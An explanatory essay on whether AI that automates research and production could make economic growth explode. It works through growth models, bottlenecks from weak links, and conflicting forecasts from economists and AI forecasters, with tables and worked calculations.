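Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) conclude that AI able to do most human work could plausibly make economic growth about ten times as fast, as the industrial revolution did. They consider nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and find that none decisively rules this out. It remains unclear how strong the feedback would be and what might limit it.

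### When feedback becomes acceleration

Many inventions help people invent, but most of them don't set off an explosion of further invention. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, gives the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper copier. It saved Xerox's engineers a little time in designing the next copier, but the effect died out almost at once.

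The idea production function shows what a lasting effect requires. Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort *S* is proportional to the level of the technology, *A*. Then

growth rate of *A* = α × *A*^λ × *A*^(−β) = α × *A*^(λ−β)

Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, because the extra researchers then more than make up for the extra difficulty. With λ at 1 and the β of 0.2 that Bloom and colleagues found for computer chips, each doubling of *A* would raise its growth rate by 74%. MacAskill and Moorhouse take a β of 3.1 for the whole economy from the same study, a little below the 3.4 used earlier. With that β, each doubling would cut the growth rate to less than a quarter of its previous level.

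AI software seems to be close to the threshold. If progress is steady, λ/β equals the continuous growth rate of *A* divided by that of *S*. AI algorithms became about three times as efficient each year over the past decade, while spending on AI hardware grew 2.5-fold a year and the computing power it bought grew 3.75-fold. If spending is the right measure of research effort, the ratio is 1.2 and growth would accelerate. If computing power is the right measure, the ratio is 0.8 and the feedback would die out.

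Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives a probability of about 50% that better software alone would sustain acceleration, 65% that better chip designs alone would, and 80% that producing more chips would. These probabilities are judgements. The feedback loops that run through chips would be slower because companies have to build factories.

### Bringing in the rest of the economy

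In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones present a framework in which explosive economic growth is possible if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. Tasks that are essential but hard to improve can prevent it.

A simple model shows where the threshold lies. Let output be *A* × *K*^*s*, where *K* is capital, *s* is capital's share of income and the number of workers is fixed. If firms reinvest a constant share of output, capital eventually grows as fast as output, and output grows 1 / (1 − *s*) times as fast as technology. Machines do all the research, and their number rises in proportion to output. Growth then accelerates if

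λ / (1 − *s*) > β

In the United States, capital's share was about 42% in 2023. Each 1% improvement in technology would therefore support about 1.7% more research, but with λ at 1 and β at 3.1, steady growth would require 3.1% more. Automating research would speed up growth for a while without making it explode. For growth to explode, the capital share would have to exceed about 68%, which would require machines to take over much more of ordinary production as well.

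This fits the conclusion Trammell and Korinek draw from reviewing many such models, that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically but automating research alone might not. Once machines can build more machines without people, the economy can double as fast as its stock of capital can. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that this would take about a year, using US government tables of the inputs needed to produce every commodity. The estimate assumes full automation but no other improvement in technology. After the initial jump, the economy would grow at a constant rate, and growth would accelerate further only if the machines also got better.

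The simple model leaves out the possibility that AI researchers become cheaper. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a model with several research sectors, where advances in one aid research in others. For example, better software helps people design chips, and better chips help people write software. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. In the model, growth explodes if these technological and economic feedbacks together outweigh the diminishing returns to research.

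Davidson and colleagues ran a simulation, which they call simple, based on trends in AI progress. When they fully automated software research and automated 5% of the work in other sectors, a singularity followed within six years. The model can therefore produce a singularity with little automation outside software, but the date depends on recent AI trends continuing.

### A century of progress in a decade

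MacAskill and Moorhouse make the narrower claim that technology would probably advance as much as it normally does in a century during the decade after AI matches the combined research effort of all human researchers. They expect AI to reach that point within two decades, and perhaps well within one.

The calculation starts from an economy in which the number of researchers grows by 4% a year and total factor productivity (TFP) by 1.25%. Fitting a century of progress at that rate into a decade requires TFP growth of 12.5% a year.

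Some of the extra research would duplicate other work, so ten times the effort would bring less than ten times the progress. If progress is proportional to effort raised to the power λ, and λ is 0.75, ten times the progress would take 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times the effort.

Ideas would also get harder to find ten times as quickly. To keep up, research effort would have to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, which compounds to another 29-fold increase over the decade. Multiplying 21.5 by 29 gives about 620.

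Finally, researchers need laboratories as well as thought. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest the formula

research effort = *C*^0.7 × *P*^0.3

where *C* is thinking, or cognitive labour, and *P* is physical labour and equipment. If *P* never grows, a 620-fold rise in research effort requires a rise in *C* of 620^(1/0.7), or about 9,800-fold. They allow for 10,000.

| | Rise over a decade |
| --- | --- |
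| Needed for ten times the pace, with no complications | 10-fold |
| Allowing for duplicated work | 21.5-fold |
| Allowing for harder ideas too | 620-fold |
| Allowing for physical experiments too | 10,000-fold |
| AI research effort, conservative scenario | 10 million-fold |
| AI research effort, aggressive scenario | 100 trillion-fold |

In the conservative scenario, training runs have stopped getting bigger, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year. The paper estimates that the current rate is at least 25-fold a year. Its table gives the conservative scenario's total rise as ten million-fold, although a later passage gives it as ten billion-fold. Even the smaller figure is a thousand times what the calculation requires.

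That margin depends on the choice of formula. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a formula in which progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort, because many experiments have to be done one after another. Ten million times the effort then raises TFP growth from 1.5% to 19.6%, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that under this formula the case "no longer seems clear".

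They argue that the need for experiments will not slow research that severely. AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the best possible experiments, get more from old data, and replace some experiments with simulations. Robots could run more of the rest. Fields that need few experiments, such as mathematics and computer science, could also advance much faster than others. Whether that would amount to a century of progress for the economy depends on how well progress in one field can make up for slow progress in another.

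### Weak links

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, people use about σ% more of it relative to the other. When σ is 0, they use the two in fixed proportions. When σ is below 1, even an unlimited amount of one input can't make up for a shortage of the other.

Suppose output *Y* depends on many tasks, where *Yᵢ* is the amount of task *i* and αᵢ is its weight. The standard formula is

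*Y* = (Σ αᵢ × *Yᵢ*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

With σ at 0.5, both exponents are −1, so the formula becomes much simpler. Let software be 2% of the economy and start everything at 1:

1/*Y* = 0.02 / software + 0.98 / everything else

If software becomes ten times as plentiful, output rises by 1.8%. If it becomes unlimited, the first term disappears and output is 1 / 0.98, a rise of about 2%. Nearly all the gain comes from the first tenfold improvement, because after that software no longer holds the economy back.

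Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use this example and then try a much bigger one. They suppose that AI becomes unlimited in all the work that people could do remotely on a computer, which they put at a third of the economy. The general formula for the gain, when tasks with a share *s* of the economy become unlimited, is

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

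| Elasticity | Unlimited software (2%) | Unlimited cognitive work (33%) | Unlimited cognitive work, if freed workers and equipment move to other tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% | 72% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 125% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 406% |
| 1 | No limit | No limit | No limit |

At Jones and Tonetti's preferred elasticity of 0.3, unlimited cognitive work raises output by only 19% (their text has 18%). But this calculation assumes that the people whose work AI takes over do nothing instead of moving to other tasks. If these people, and the equipment they used, were equally good at the remaining tasks, output would rise by 78%. In practice, an accountant may not be a good electrician, so the true gain would lie between the two. Jones and Tonetti's full model does let workers move between tasks.

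The same formula greatly lowers the result of MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculation. They use an elasticity of 1 between thinking and physical work, so enough thinking can always make up for a lack of laboratories. With the same 70% and 30% weights but an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited thinking raises research effort by a factor of only 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3. Technology would advance about 2.5 times as fast at first, far short of ten times, whether AI research effort had grown ten million-fold or 100 trillion-fold. More physical equipment would raise the limit, but only as fast as people or robots could build it.

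Evidence from the whole economy suggests an elasticity well below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that estimates the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3, and two recent papers with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these figures as upper limits on the elasticity between tasks. They also find that the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, even though computing power became much cheaper and more plentiful. If computers could easily replace everything else, that share should have risen. Nobody has an equally good estimate for research, where the elasticity between thinking and experiments matters most.

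### What if automation had stopped in 1950?

Jones and Tonetti mainly aim to measure how much past growth came from automation. In their model, people or machines can do each task, and a firm switches to machines as soon as they become cheaper. The switch itself saves almost nothing, because it happens when the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve much faster than people do.

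They split TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital share × (improvement of machines − improvement of workers)

For American business from 1950 to 2023, this is roughly −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or 1.2% a year. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers did at theirs, and this gap accounts for almost all of the growth.

They then imagine that firms stopped giving machines new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they had. About a third of tasks would have become extremely cheap, while people would have kept doing the rest by hand. By 2023, capital would have earned almost none of the economy's income, instead of 42%, and improving machines further would have added almost nothing. At least 87% of TFP growth since 1950 would have disappeared. So growth has depended on machines taking on new tasks as well as getting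 better at old ones.

The weakest part of the study is the measure of automation. Official statistics don't record how many tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate the share that was automated in each decade. For business as a whole, the estimates were 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call this step "heroic" and have not yet repeated it many times to see how much the estimates vary.

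The result depends heavily on the estimated rate of automation. If the true rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the smallest gap between machines and workers that fits the data falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the paper gives no figure for the lost growth. The choice of elasticity matters less. An elasticity of 0.1 lowers the loss from 87% to 57%, and one of 0.5 raises it to 134%, which means that TFP would have fallen. The calculation also assumes that engineers would have kept improving the same machines just as quickly, although they would probably have worked on something else.

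### Two futures

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add a research sector that also uses machines. More automation produces more ideas, which improve machines and so allow more automation. They run the model with two assumptions about how fast machines improve.

| | AI continues the historical pattern | The whole economy behaves like the computer industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How much faster machines improve than workers | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
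| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Outcome if machines can eventually do every task | Explosion, but after 2100 | Infinite income before 2060 |

In both cases, growth in US income per person would accelerate after 150 years at a steady rate. In the first case, however, people would hardly notice, because income in 2060 would be only 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%.

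They also vary whether machines can ever do the last few tasks. If people must always do 3% of tasks, the explosion never happens, and growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, assumed to be 0.5% a year. But in the historical case, growth looks the same for the next 75 years whether or not machines can eventually do every task, so nobody could tell from economic data before 2100 which outcome to expect.

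The slow result is also closer to an explosion than it seems. The model's feedback has a strength Φ, which combines the difficulty of finding ideas with the use of machines. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. Below 1, and with population growing by 1% a year, it settles in the very long run at

growth rate = Φ × 1% / (1 − Φ)

In the historical case, Φ is 0.95, so growth eventually reaches 19% a year. At 0.90 it would reach 9%, and at 0.98 it would reach 49%. Small errors in the inputs therefore greatly change the eventual growth rate, but they matter little for the next few decades because growth approaches that rate so slowly.

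The second case is a thought experiment about extreme speed. It starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate. Even so, the singularity takes about 40 years to arrive because the economy has to automate its weak links one after another.

### How long can weak links last?

Critics mostly accept that weak links exist but expect AI to remove them faster. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, an online reply to Jones and Tonetti, points out that their model contains nothing specific to AI and that a growth economist would have recognised all its parts ten years ago. In the model, each new idea improves machines at every task in fixed proportions, and researchers can't choose to work on the tasks that hold the economy back.

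As automation makes some tasks cheap, the remaining ones take up a growing share of the economy, so the reward for automating them rises. If AI produced nearly everything except building work, builders' wages would rise sharply, and so would spending on robots that could build. This argument is strongest for tasks that are merely difficult to automate. It is weaker where customers want a person, as they may in nursery schools or professional sport, both of which Jones and Tonetti mention.

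The historical rate of automation may also be a poor guide to the future. Each year since 1950, machines have taken over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did. At that rate, the number of remaining tasks halves in about 41 years, compared with 17 years at the computer industry's rate of about 4%. Many AI researchers expect AI to take over most cognitive tasks within a few years, which would be faster than any rate in the data.

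The speed of the change makes a large difference to growth even if the elasticity is low. In the table above, unlimited cognitive work raises output by up to 78% at an elasticity of 0.3. That would add about 1.5% a year if it took 40 years, or about 12% a year if it took five. In the five-year case, growth would fall again afterwards unless AI began doing other tasks.

This helps explain why some models give much higher growth. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that in its model, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and exceeding 30% requires automating roughly 50% to 70%. Davidson and colleagues likewise find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough, but none of these models can show that it will. Their speed of automation is based on trends in AI, whereas Jones and Tonetti base theirs on the past 70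 years of the economy. This choice affects the results more than the rest of the mathematics does.

### The same formula, different forecasts

Forecasts for the next decade disagree even when economists use the same method. Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel prize in economics in 2024, expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expect about 0.7 points. According to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, both used one formula and put different numbers into it. In simplified form, it is

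TFP gain = share of tasks AI can affect × share of those worth automating soon × average cost saving

*Productivity growth*, an online explainer, puts Acemoglu's first two inputs at about a fifth and about a quarter, so AI takes over roughly 5% of tasks within the decade. If it saves 14% of the cost of each task, the total gain is 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.14, or 0.7% over the decade, about 0.07 percentage points a year. To reach 0.7 points a year, AI would have to take over about half of all tasks with the same saving, or 20% of tasks with a 35% saving on each.

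The inputs go out of date quickly, because each year AI can do more tasks and costs less. The formula also counts only savings on work that people already do. It leaves out new products and faster research, so it can't produce lasting acceleration whatever the inputs. Acemoglu's low figure therefore estimates what AI adds by making existing work cheaper, and is little evidence about the feedback that Davidson and colleagues study.

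| Forecast or scenario | Period | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu | Decade from 2024 | Less than 0.1 points a year added to TFP growth |
| Aghion and Bunel | Decade from 2024 | About 0.7 points a year added to TFP growth |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest scenario | By 2030 | Less than 0.5 points added to GDP growth |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | By 2030 | GDP growth of 15% a year |
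| Moll and Imas | Next 10–15 years | GDP growth of perhaps 4–5% a year |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | No date given | GDP growth of 10–15% a year |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness* (2024) | Following decade | GDP growth of 30% a year or more |

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), written for Anthropic's research institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues describe scenarios without saying which is most likely. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. They also surveyed American adults, whose median answers implied that AI would raise GDP by 8% by 2030, a figure between those in the modest and extreme scenarios. Charles Jones also wrote the weak-links paper with Tonetti. The two papers' numbers differ so much mainly because they rest on different assumptions about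 how quickly AI takes over tasks.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, reject the higher forecasts in the table. They think AI's capabilities are already exploding, but that growth above 10% in the next 10 to 15 years is "extremely unlikely" because AI will affect GDP with long and variable delays. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100. Their baseline of 4–5% would still be at least twice the long-run growth rate of US income per person.

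Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a similar view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they argue that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on easily checked work and on open-ended work.

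The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster change in AI itself. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also from November 2026, all the authors think that AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow it down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

That forecast is about what AI can do, while Moll and Imas forecast its effect on GDP, so both could be right. If AI outperformed experts at nearly everything by 2028 and growth was still below 5% in 2035, that would be strong evidence that weak links and slow organisations matter more for growth than intelligence does. Growth of 15% in the early 2030s would be equally strong evidence against that view.

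### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015 and published in 2021, Nordhaus proposed several tests for early signs of explosive growth. He reasoned that cheap computing can make growth explode only if computers can easily replace other inputs. If they can, computers should take a growing share of the economy even as their prices fall, and capital should take a growing share of income. Capital should also grow faster than output, while productivity and wages rise at increasing rates. Most of his tests came out negative, and he concluded that the singularity was not near.

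Newer data still give a mixed answer.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Recent US evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Computers earn a growing share of income | No: about 4.3% around 2000, 3.0% recently |
| Capital earns a growing share of income | Yes: 33% in 2000, 42% in 2023 |
| Productivity growth keeps rising | Unclear: output per hour has grown faster since 2023, but TFP adjusted for utilisation fell in the year to mid-2026 |

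Capital's share of income rose by about 0.4 percentage points a year between 2000 and 2023. At that pace, it would reach the simple model's 68% threshold in about 2089. The rise may also have causes unrelated to automation, such as firms gaining more power to set prices.

The share of income that goes to computers is the more direct test. If AI can easily replace other inputs, that share should rise and stay high after the boom in data-centre building ends, even as computing keeps getting cheaper. The share fell for two decades, but those figures cover little of the recent spending on AI data centres.
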